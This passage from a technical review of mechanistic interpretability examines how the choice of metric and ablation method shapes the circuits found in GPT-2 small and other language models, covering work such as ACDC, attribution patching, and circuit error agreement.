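The difference therefore shrinks towards c. Llama models use a final norm with no bias, so c is zero and the sign can't change. In GPT-2 small, c is about −1 for "Mary" minus "John". If the difference is 0.5, a divisor more than 1.5 times as large would make the model prefer "John". At the average difference of 3.56, the divisor would have to be more than 4.5 times as large. If "John" is the right answer, the constant favours it and a positive difference stays positive. Entropy neurons should therefore leave the sign unchanged on almost all IOI prompts, except when the two names are nearly tied.

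These neurons can have a much larger effect on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the divisor grows by about 11%, which shrinks every gap between logits by a tenth, ignoring the bias. On the milk-bottle prompt, the logit for "John" is 2.74 below the logit for "Mary", so "John" becomes 1.3 times as probable relative to "Mary". A token whose logit is 10 below becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to "Mary". Thousands of unlikely tokens can gain probability this way, but the difference between the two names only falls from 2.74 to 2.47. A reader who saw only that difference might think the neuron suppresses "Mary" in particular.

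The common method of adding up components' contributions with the normalization divisor held fixed gives an entropy neuron a score near zero, because the neuron acts by changing that divisor. Attention heads also affect the divisor. Baroni and colleagues compared this method with actually subtracting each head's output in GPT-2 small, and found an average error of 49% in the effect on the correct token's logit. They measured single logits on ordinary text, and the error could be smaller for the difference between two names' logits.

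Stolfo and colleagues also found a setting in which entropy neurons have a large effect. They gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens repeated twice. On the second pass the model can predict each token by copying, and one entropy neuron, 11.2378, becomes much more active. When they capped its activation at its earlier average, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron appears to lower the model's confidence when it copies, which reduces the loss when the copied token is wrong.

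Three induction heads help activate the entropy neuron, and two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, belong to the IOI circuit. The effect may be weak in the IOI task because an IOI prompt repeats only one name, but the shared heads are a reason to look for entropy neurons there.

Similar mechanisms appear in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that Llama and Mistral models keep largely the same entropy neurons after the training that turns them into assistants. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder features that write to the same kind of low-impact directions. Some of these features change the output's entropy through the final norm.

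Entropy neurons may affect a model's answer as well as its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons made the model switch between these two sources more often than ablating random sets of neurons did. Rescaling the logits can't change the answer if the model always outputs its highest-scoring token and its final norm has no bias, so a switch under those conditions would mean that the neurons also affect some logits directly.

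Token frequency neurons work without the layer norm. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. If f is a token's frequency and a measures how strongly the neuron acts, then the change to the difference between two names is

a × [ln f(Mary) − ln f(John)]

Suppose a is 0.2, and "John" is twice as common as "Mary" while "the" is 500 times as common as "Mary". The neuron shifts the difference between the two names by only 0.14 in favour of "John", but it raises "the" by 1.24 relative to "Mary", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 3.5. If a study uses each pair of names in both roles and the neuron responds equally in both cases, even the 0.14 cancels in the average.

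The effect of token frequency neurons can also be hard to infer from their weights. One in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, but this brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

### When the two prompts give the same value

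A suitable measure can reveal all these components, but only if the experiment changes their outputs. If a component's output is the same on both prompts, swapping one for the other changes no later calculation, so all 50,000 logits stay the same and the KL divergence is zero. Zhang and Nanda make this point in a footnote about their imagined name-boosting head.

Patching between two prompts can hide a component that does the same thing on both. Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, for example, both call for a country. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of every country on both prompts. It may be the main reason that "Germany" beats "the", but patching it between these runs has no effect.

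To find what determines the kind of answer a model gives, a researcher needs prompts that call for different kinds. For another case, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using one prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country. Both prompts are about the same landmark, so patching between them shows what determines whether the model names a city or a country.

The choice of which words to change also matters in the IOI task. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, only one of the three name movers stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they instead changed the first mention of each name, nearly every method they tried found all three.

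### What ablation puts back

Ablation has the same problem, because researchers have to replace a component's output with something. Wang and colleagues decided against averaging over IOI sentences because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. By the same reasoning, their averages over three-name sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, since nearly all of those sentences also lead up to a name.

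A simple case shows how. Suppose a head adds w(name), the unembedding vector of whichever name it copies. Over many sentences about Alice, Bob, Charlie and others, its average output is the average of their vectors:

average output = [w(Alice) + w(Bob) + w(Charlie) + …] / number of names

Averaging the vectors largely cancels the parts that distinguish one name from another and leaves what they have in common. Adding this average to the stream should raise the logits of first names as a group. Ablation would then turn a head that copies one particular name into one that promotes names in general, and the logit difference can't show this change.

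Wang and colleagues count the same attention head at two positions as two separate parts, and their circuit contains 1.1% of these parts. When they test the circuit alone, they replace the outputs of the other 98.9% with averages. We can't tell from the circuit's score how much of its preference for names over other words comes from these averages.

Stolfo and colleagues measured a similar effect on repeated text. The activation of neuron 11.2378 averaged about 9 during the repeated passage. When they made the most important induction head attend only to the start of the text, which effectively turns it off, the activation fell to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. The average no longer contained the token to copy, but it still carried a general signal that the text was repeating.

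Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running throughout their main experiments and tested them only in an appendix. There, ablating the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating any other one alone had little effect. This tested only the choice between the names, so it could miss a layer that mainly promotes names as a group. The entropy and token frequency neurons are also in the MLPs, so a search limited to attention heads can't find them, whatever it measures. The "direct" effect of a head on the logits, as Wang and colleagues measured it, also includes whatever later MLPs do with that head's output.

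The values an ablation substitutes can also make a circuit look better than the full model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names, made by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. The published algorithm drops every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output.

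| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model because the ablation removes most of the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit keeps the paths into its repetition-detecting heads only from the second "John" and replaces the others with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a clear signal about "John" and almost none about "Mary". In effect, the researchers' choice of what to ablate determines which name the circuit avoids. Standard IOI prompts don't reveal this problem because "John" is the only repeated name in them.

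One way to check for such effects is to repeat an ablation with a very different replacement. Dahiya and Blondin did this with the model's state at the second mention of the repeated name. In the early Pythia 160M model, the logit difference rose by 0.95 when they replaced that state with one from a sentence with another name in that position, and by 0.92 when they used random numbers of the same overall size. In the trained model, both replacements lowered it by about 4.1. Since random numbers carry no name, the effect must come from removing the original state rather than introducing a competing name.

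### What a wider measure can and can't reveal

Whether a wider measure helps depends on what the intervention does to the component:

| Effect of the intervention | Two-name logit difference | Whole-vocabulary measure |
|---|---|---|
| The component's output stays the same | No change | No change |
| Both names' logits change equally, relative to other tokens | No change | Change |
| The two names' logits change by different amounts | Change | Change |

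A whole-vocabulary measure such as KL divergence can reveal heads that promote both names, if the patch or ablation changes what those heads write. It can also show how much an entropy neuron flattens the output distribution, if the researcher includes MLPs in the search and lets the layer norm's divisor change. Two simpler measures would help interpret the result: the names' combined probability would show whether a component promotes names in general, and the entropy would show whether it changes the model's confidence.

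If both prompts end in "gave a drink to", no measure of this kind can explain why GPT-2 small predicts a name. Explaining that requires a comparison prompt that leads to another sort of word, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought a", and ablation averages from text in which a name isn't expected next. The measure also has to change, because the effect of a component that raises all names equally would still cancel in the difference between "Mary" and "John".

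In such an experiment, the new prompt changes the verb and the grammar along with the expected word, so patching would find more components, some of which would have little to do with names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between prompts when searching for components and broad ones when confirming a circuit. They also warn that KL divergence reflects variation that a researcher may not care about.

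Measuring more output tokens on IOI prompts would show how negative heads redistribute probability across the vocabulary, but not that suppressing copies is usually helpful. McDougall and colleagues could see this only because they ran the model on text where the copied word is often wrong.

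## How the choice of metric changes the circuit that is found

Several studies keep the model and the prompts fixed and change only the metric, the number that researchers calculate from the output after each intervention. A different metric can change where a computation appears to happen, cause researchers to miss an attention head, or make a damaged model look partly repaired. In an automated search, it also changes which connections the algorithm deletes.

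### Locating a fact in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda re-examined the hypothesis that language models retrieve facts mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, for comparison, "The Colosseum is in". At each token position in the comparison run, they replaced the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers with those from the first prompt. They used two metrics for how well this recovered the original answer, the probability of "Paris" and the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

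To compare positions, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| How the comparison run differs | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another landmark replaces the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject's token vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the landmark is replaced, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the two metrics disagree about which position matters more. Zhang and Nanda found the same pattern with other numbers of layers and checked it in GPT-J, a larger model.

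They don't explain the gap, but the exponential in softmax is a likely cause. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and one patch raises its logit by 1 while another raises it by 4. The first adds 1.7 percentage points and the second adds 34.5, so an effect 4 times as large in logits is about 21 times as large in probability. The strongest location therefore stands out more on a probability plot than on a logit plot, and a sharp peak in probability is weak evidence that the other locations contribute little.

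### A negative head that probability misses

Zhang and Nanda ran a similar comparison on the IOI task with GPT-2 small. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary" to make the comparison prompt, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Probability and logit difference both detected three of the four S-inhibition heads. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit, but probability missed 11.10.

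In the comparison run, the original correct name has an average probability of only 3%, so no patch can lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. The average effect across heads was +0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts the threshold for detecting a negative head at −2.7 points. A head would have to remove nearly all of the 3% to reach that threshold, and head 11.10 fell short at −2.2 points.

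The problem is worse when the comparison prompt contains none of the original names. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original correct name fell to 0.05% in the comparison run. Measuring probability then revealed neither negative head, while measuring logit difference still revealed both.

Patching in the other direction would let the probability change more. Suppose a negative head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1. Restoring the head in a comparison run where "Mary" has a probability of 3% lowers that probability by 1.9 points. Removing it from a normal run where "Mary" has a probability of 49% raises that probability by about 23 points. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, so their result is a reason for caution about using probability when the answer is already unlikely, but it doesn't show that probability always misses negative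 heads.

The ranking of metrics also depends on how researchers damage the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda added noise instead of replacing the name, probability and KL divergence each detected both negative heads but only two of the S-inhibition heads. Both metrics also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts how this early head behaves.

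### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference also has a serious weakness, because a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. Suppose the comparison prompt swaps the two names' roles, giving a logit difference of −3.56 where the normal run has +3.56. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely, the logit difference rises to 0 and the normalised score is 0.5. By this measure the patch has restored half of the normal behaviour, although the output now carries no information about the prompt. A milder patch that shrinks every gap between logits by a fifth would score 0.1, enough to look like a modest contribution from a real circuit component.

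Measuring the right name's own probability reveals the damage in the extreme case, where all 50,000 tokens become equally likely. If "Mary" starts at 1.4% in the comparison run, it falls to about 0.002%. Heimersheim and Nanda list probability and log probability as free of this false positive. That is true for severe damage, but slight flattening can still raise the right answer's probability when the wrong one dominates, because some of the wrong answer's probability moves to the next most likely tokens.

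They list several other pitfalls:

| Metric | What can mislead |
|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | Its zero point is arbitrary, and it rises when a component boosts many tokens at once |
| Log probability of the right answer | It barely changes once the right answer is the clear favourite, and it can rise because rival tokens fall |
| Probability of the right answer | The same change in logits has a large or small effect depending on the starting point |
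| Accuracy or rank | It changes only when one token overtakes another |

One of their examples shows several of these effects. They patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted the metrics together. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last few competitors. The probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. After that, the probability and log probability level off. A researcher who plotted only one of these curves could conclude that layer 15 was decisive, that layer 17 was, or that the answer built up gradually.

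Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice of metric matters most in exploratory work, where researchers need to give partial credit to many components. They expect all metrics to agree when researchers are testing a finished hypothesis, and they consider accuracy a reasonable choice there because it measures whether the model gets the answer right.

### One token against all the others

Log-odds, the basis of the refusal score described earlier, can also serve as a metric for a single answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, used them to study how Llama 2 chat models avoid an answer they have been told not to give. For "Mary", the formula is

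log-odds = ln [P(Mary) / (1 − P(Mary))] = z(Mary) − ln (sum of e^z over all other tokens)

The second form differs from the logit difference only in its second term, which pools every token other than "Mary" instead of using "John" alone. On the earlier hypothetical prompt, adding 2 to the logits of both names raises the log-odds of "Mary" from −0.04 to 1.80, although the logit difference stays the same. The gain is slightly less than 2 because "John" also becomes more likely.

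*Forbidden Facts* includes a short proof that adding *c* to one token's logit, with all others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly *c*, whatever its starting probability. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.2, which raises its log-odds by 9.2 but its probability by less than 1 percentage point and its log probability by only 0.01. Log-odds also avoid the floor that hid head 11.10, because lowering the logit of "Mary" by 1 lowers its log-odds by 1 whether its probability starts at 3% or 49%.

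In the main experiment, the researchers told the model to answer truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word, then had it complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". They forbade "California" in the first run and an incorrect answer, such as "Florida", in the second. They split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components. They then moved each component's output from the first run into the second, one at a time, holding the other components fixed, and measured the change in the log-odds of "California".

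The 35 highest-ranked components suppressed the right answer as strongly as all 1,057 did. Studying these heads led to an attack that supports the ranking. One of them tended to attend to "California" even when another word was forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, describing the assistant as "from California" cut the probability of the right answer from 96.3% to 17.7%. Restoring only the top suppressing head raised it to 37.3%, enough to make the right answer the top answer again.

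This supports the claim that the heads matter, but *Forbidden Facts* argues for log-odds on mathematical grounds and doesn't repeat the ranking with other metrics. A component can increase the log-odds of "California" by raising it relative to "Florida" alone or relative to every other token, and the log-odds alone don't show which happened. A logit difference shows the change relative to one chosen alternative.

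### How ACDC decides what to delete

The experiments so far score components one at a time. In an automated search, each deletion affects the next, so the metric can have a larger effect. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, permanently deletes a connection if

D(model ‖ subgraph without the connection) − D(model ‖ subgraph) < τ

Here D is the KL divergence over the vocabulary, averaged over the prompts. The threshold τ limits how much one deletion can increase D, so a lower τ keeps more of the model.

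Conmy and colleagues repeated the searches with each task's own metric instead of KL divergence. They compared the results with the published circuits by AUC, the area under a curve, which is 1 for a perfect search. The curve plots the share of the circuit's connections found against the share of other connections wrongly included, as the threshold varies. They also tested Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components it can mask, and HISP, which ranks components by an importance score.

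| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric | HISP, KL | HISP, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Python docstrings | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

ACDC matches the published circuits much better with KL divergence than with the task metric on two of the three tasks, but HISP does slightly better with the task metric on all three. Some individual runs are also better than the averages over thresholds suggest. At one threshold, for example, ACDC with the greater-than task's own metric kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of them in the published circuit.

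Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC works better on the docstring task with the task metric, but in their table for replaced activations, the setting they describe, KL divergence scores slightly higher (0.982 against 0.972). The task metric scores higher when they ablate with zeros (0.929 against 0.906). Neither gap is large enough to support a strong preference.

The docstring circuits also show a limit of this kind of scoring. The full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 between the correct argument name and the wrong ones.

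| Docstring circuit | Connections | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Published circuit, rebuilt connection by connection | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The 34-connection circuit closely resembles the published one, which raises its AUC, but both circuits favour a wrong argument name and so fail the task. The circuit found with logit difference does the task and is closer to the model's full output than the 34-connection circuit. However, it has nearly three times as many connections, so the metric isn't the only difference between the two. Their thresholds aren't comparable either, because one is in units of KL divergence and the other in logits.

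### Why the same metric can find or miss negative heads

With logit difference as its metric, ACDC never recovered the negative heads of the IOI circuit at any threshold τ. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads with the same metric because they looked for large effects in either direction. When ACDC maximises logit difference, it keeps a connection only if deleting it lowers the score by at least τ. Deleting a negative head's connection raises the score, so ACDC always deletes it.

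The same rule can produce a subgraph that does the task more strongly than the model. Some small IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15. Conmy and colleagues regard such subgraphs as inaccurate, since a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, including how strongly it does the task.

Matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it is an obvious repair, but it makes a component's value depend on when the search reaches it. With this metric, the search deletes a connection if doing so moves the subgraph's score closer to the model's or only slightly further away. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.56 and deleting a certain head lowers the subgraph's logit difference by 0.5. If the subgraph is at 4.5, the deletion moves it closer to the target, so the search drops the head. If the subgraph is at 3.0, the deletion moves it 0.5 further away, so the search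 keeps the head unless the threshold is above 0.5.

In one run of an early modified version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Conmy and colleagues compare this with 3.55, which they attribute to the IOI circuit, although it is almost exactly the full model's average in the original IOI study. On their own prompts, they report 4.11 for the model and 3.24 for the circuit. The subgraph's range extends above and below all of these values, so the discrepancy over the 3.55 figure doesn't affect the argument.

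They also tried deleting only the connections whose removal changed the score only slightly in either direction. This rule should protect strong negative heads, but on the IOI task it matched the published circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did.

KL divergence avoids both problems in principle, because it is never negative and any departure from the model's output raises it, but ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all from the published circuit and none negative. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some to the negative heads and some to heads that the original study hadn't identified, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

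Whether ACDC keeps a negative head can depend on the threshold. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.5, and deleting its connection to the output raises the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 61%. If the subgraph's output matched the model's before the deletion, the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.031. ACDC would delete this head at the larger threshold and keep it at the smaller one. The logit difference would change by 0.5, a clear effect for any search that counts both increases and decreases.

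### Why gradient methods struggle with KL divergence

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients, which give the rate at which the metric changes as each internal value changes:

estimated effect = (comparison value − normal value) · gradient of the metric

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this formula to every connection. They point out that it fails for KL divergence from the model's original output. Before any intervention, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. The formula therefore estimates that every connection has zero effect, however important it is.

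The true effect isn't zero, but it grows with the square of the change. If an intervention shifts one token's logit by a small amount δ and the token has probability *p*, then

D ≈ ½ × *p* × (1 − *p*) × δ²

When "Mary" has a probability of 49%, shifting its logit by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of about 0.031, the figure in the ACDC example, while shifting it by 0.1 gives only 0.001. The logit difference changes by the full 0.5 or 0.1. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, two components that each shift the logit by 0.5 in the same direction together cause about four times the divergence of one. Scoring them separately therefore underestimates their joint effect.

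Syed and colleagues used the task metrics to avoid the zero gradient. Their method had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks they shared with ACDC, while ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. But their method's estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching. So a method can closely match a published circuit without accurately measuring each connection's effect.

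Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved the problem with EAP-IG, a method that blends the token vectors of the comparison prompt and the normal prompt in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. On most blends the output differs from the normal output, so the KL divergence has a usable gradient. They found that five blends were enough. The last blend is the normal prompt itself, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, so with this metric all the information comes from the other four.

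The technique also helps when an ordinary metric is flat at the normal prompt but changes further along the path. Hanna and colleagues then choose connections by the absolute size of their scores. They note that keeping only the connections with the highest positive scores would produce a circuit that does the task better but leaves out components that matter because they hurt performance. Choosing by absolute size addresses the problem of negative heads without switching to KL divergence.

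### Narrow questions and whole outputs

Heimersheim and Nanda mainly object that KL divergence also tracks variation researchers may not care about. Suppose that on an IOI prompt the model gives "the" a probability of 20% and "them" 5%, and deleting a connection swaps the two. The names' probabilities don't change, but the KL divergence is 0.21, almost seven times that for the negative head above. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC would keep this connection and delete the negative head's.

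Keeping a component that doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", but does help explain what the model writes after "gave a drink to", is a mistake only if the question is about that choice. The AUC scores can't be used to decide whether such components belong in the circuit, because they count every connection outside the published circuit as an error, and that circuit was itself found using logit difference. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 may be irrelevant, or they may contribute to parts of the output that logit difference ignores. Finding out would require measuring each head's effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

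Conmy and colleagues nonetheless call KL divergence "the least flawed of all metrics we tried", partly because it applies to any next-token prediction without a list of right and wrong answers. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, mainly because it excludes heads that promote names in general. These recommendations suit different tasks. An algorithm that deletes thousands of connections needs a score that doesn't improve when the circuit behaves less like the model. A researcher who patches one head at a time can inspect the individual logits and usually wants to isolate one mechanism.

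*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) is the purest example of the narrow approach. It runs each of two answer tokens through the model on its own and subtracts the resulting final-layer vectors to get a direction. A component's direct score is how far its output moves along that direction between the normal and comparison prompts. The paper says of this direction that "any component orthogonal to it is irrelevant to the task". The method also gives indirect credit to components that influence others, but a head that only made both answer tokens more likely would still get no credit.

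Their circuits score about as well as those from gradient methods on several tasks and models. But the evaluation measures faithfulness on the same narrow tasks, so it can't detect what the direction leaves out. Another of their experiments shows how much the metric can affect a comparison between interventions. They tried to reverse the model's choice on IOI prompts by moving its activations along these directions, and compared the result with ordinary patching. The right name's probability fell to 1.4% with their method and to 0.0% with patching, so the two results look nearly the same by that metric. The logit differences were −4.07 and −7.34, which means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed 26-fold.

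Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more practical problem with KL divergence. In Pythia-160M, some tokens' probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, even in double precision, which made the divergence infinite. Calculating log probabilities directly from the logits generally prevents this rounding, but Wu and colleagues reported only logit and probability differences. They say that their KL experiments gave no qualitatively different results.

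That is some evidence that the metric matters less than the ACDC scores suggest, but their conclusions concern how much circuits vary between sets of prompts, and they don't publish a direct comparison of the circuits found with each metric. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Circuits also changed when they drew new prompts from the same templates. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for their IOI searches, so the large gap they found between KL divergence and logit difference may not hold for other wordings. To separate the metric's effect from this variation, a study would have to repeat each search on fresh prompts and compare how much circuits differ within each metric with how much they differ between metrics.

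## Whether circuits reproduce the full output and the model's mistakes

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average score on the task, but a circuit can score well and still give different answers from the model on particular prompts. Prompts that the model gets wrong are especially useful for checking this, because a circuit that merely solves the task will answer them correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran this check on published circuits and on circuits found by automated search.

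### Agreement on right and wrong answers

On each prompt, Zhang and colleagues record the model's choice, which is the candidate token with the highest logit. A prompt counts as an error if this choice isn't the correct answer. They then run the circuit with everything else ablated and calculate two figures:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct prompts on which the circuit makes the same choice.
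- Error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice.

In the IOI task, the candidates are the two names, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong one, the subject, on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the published 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated searches on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. The searches were ACDC, the gradient method EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to switch off. They ran Edge Pruning from three random starting points and averaged the agreement of the three circuits. All three searches used KL divergence to measure how closely a circuit matched the model's output over the whole vocabulary, and none used the right answers.

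| IOI circuit, mean ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, three circuits of 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

On about 85% of the prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the published circuit picks the right one. Over the 100,000 prompts, the error rates imply that the circuit repeats about 134 of the model's 884 errors and makes roughly 500 others on prompts that the model gets right. The circuit and the model have similar error rates but mostly fail on different prompts. They would still agree on almost 99% of all prompts, because errors are so rare.

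In each of these failures, the circuit and the model differ on which of the two names has the higher logit. The logit difference on that prompt would show this, so the failures aren't due to the narrow choice of tokens, but averaging over prompts hides them. If a circuit were off by 2 logits on all 884 errors and exact on every other prompt, its average logit difference would be off by only 0.018.

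Searching with KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, partly because it is also an average over prompts, and the model was wrong on only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts. Reversing a close decision also adds very little to the KL divergence. Suppose the two names together have half of the probability, and the model's logit for the subject is 0.3 higher than its logit for the other name. A circuit that reverses this gap gives the opposite answer, but its KL divergence from the model is only about 0.02 nats.

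When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over the 100,000 test prompts, the resulting circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

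The rarity of errors also can't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct choices, because Gemma 2 2B gets 38% of the search examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Results on the Python docstring task were more mixed. The small model studied picks a wrong argument name on 35% of prompts. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%), but it disagreed with the model on about a third of all prompts. For the published docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small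 gap is therefore a good sign only if agreement is high on both.

### Are the errors just close calls?

A model's errors may tend to occur when its top two choices have similar logits, so that even a slightly inaccurate circuit could swap them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly and for which the gap between its top two logits was within 0.1 of the gap for the error.

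Matching correct prompts to errors by how close the model's decision was removed some of the gaps in agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct prompts, 46.7% of matched correct prompts and 54.9% of errors. On the easier ARC questions, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three of the larger sizes. In the IOI task, every circuit still agreed with the model much more often on matched correct prompts than on errors.

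The matched IOI prompts also provide a harder test. A circuit that explains the model's errors well should choose the subject often when the model does and rarely when it doesn't. With only two candidates, a circuit that disagrees with the model on a prompt the model got right must have chosen the subject. Under mean ablation, the ACDC circuit chose the subject on 11.3% of the matched errors and on 8.9% of the equally close prompts that the model got right, so it provides almost no information about which close prompts the model will get wrong. The published circuit did somewhat better, at 14.8% and 5.1%, and the EAP-IG circuit did best, at 42.4% and 18.1%.

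Because these circuits favour the right name too strongly, adding a constant to the subject's logit makes them reproduce more of the model's errors without explaining any. Zhang and colleagues used this shift as a control. In one attempted repair, they took the replacement values for ablation from prompts that the model gets wrong, which raised agreement on errors. But the constant shift reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as much agreement on correct answers, so the repair may only have corrected a general bias.

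### Missing heads

Some of the failures come from heads that the circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues started from the published IOI circuit and searched 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one head's output at one position, such as the recipient's name. The search rewarded agreement with the model's errors and penalised both large sets of additions and lost agreement with the model's correct answers. It selected 63 additions, more than twice the number of heads in the original circuit.

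The researchers then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model had answered incorrectly. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on its correct answers. The extended circuit therefore matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding the half-point limit the researchers had set.

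Two controls support the selection. Shifting the logits towards the subject, with the same loss of correct agreement, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random extensions of similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Adding random parts of the model therefore typically doubles error agreement, but the selected additions raise it much more.

Patching experiments on the 137 recovered errors showed two ways in which the missing heads change the answer. In the more common one, the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second occurrence of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from that name, but with the altered signal, the name movers copy it. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and "Courtney gave a bone to" someone.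 GPT-2 small favours "Courtney", while the published circuit favours "Sara". Transferring only the altered signal into the published circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

The researchers also took the information that the added heads had read from the object and replaced it with information from a version of the sentence about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. It remains unknown what about a bone, as opposed to a snack, causes the model's mistake.

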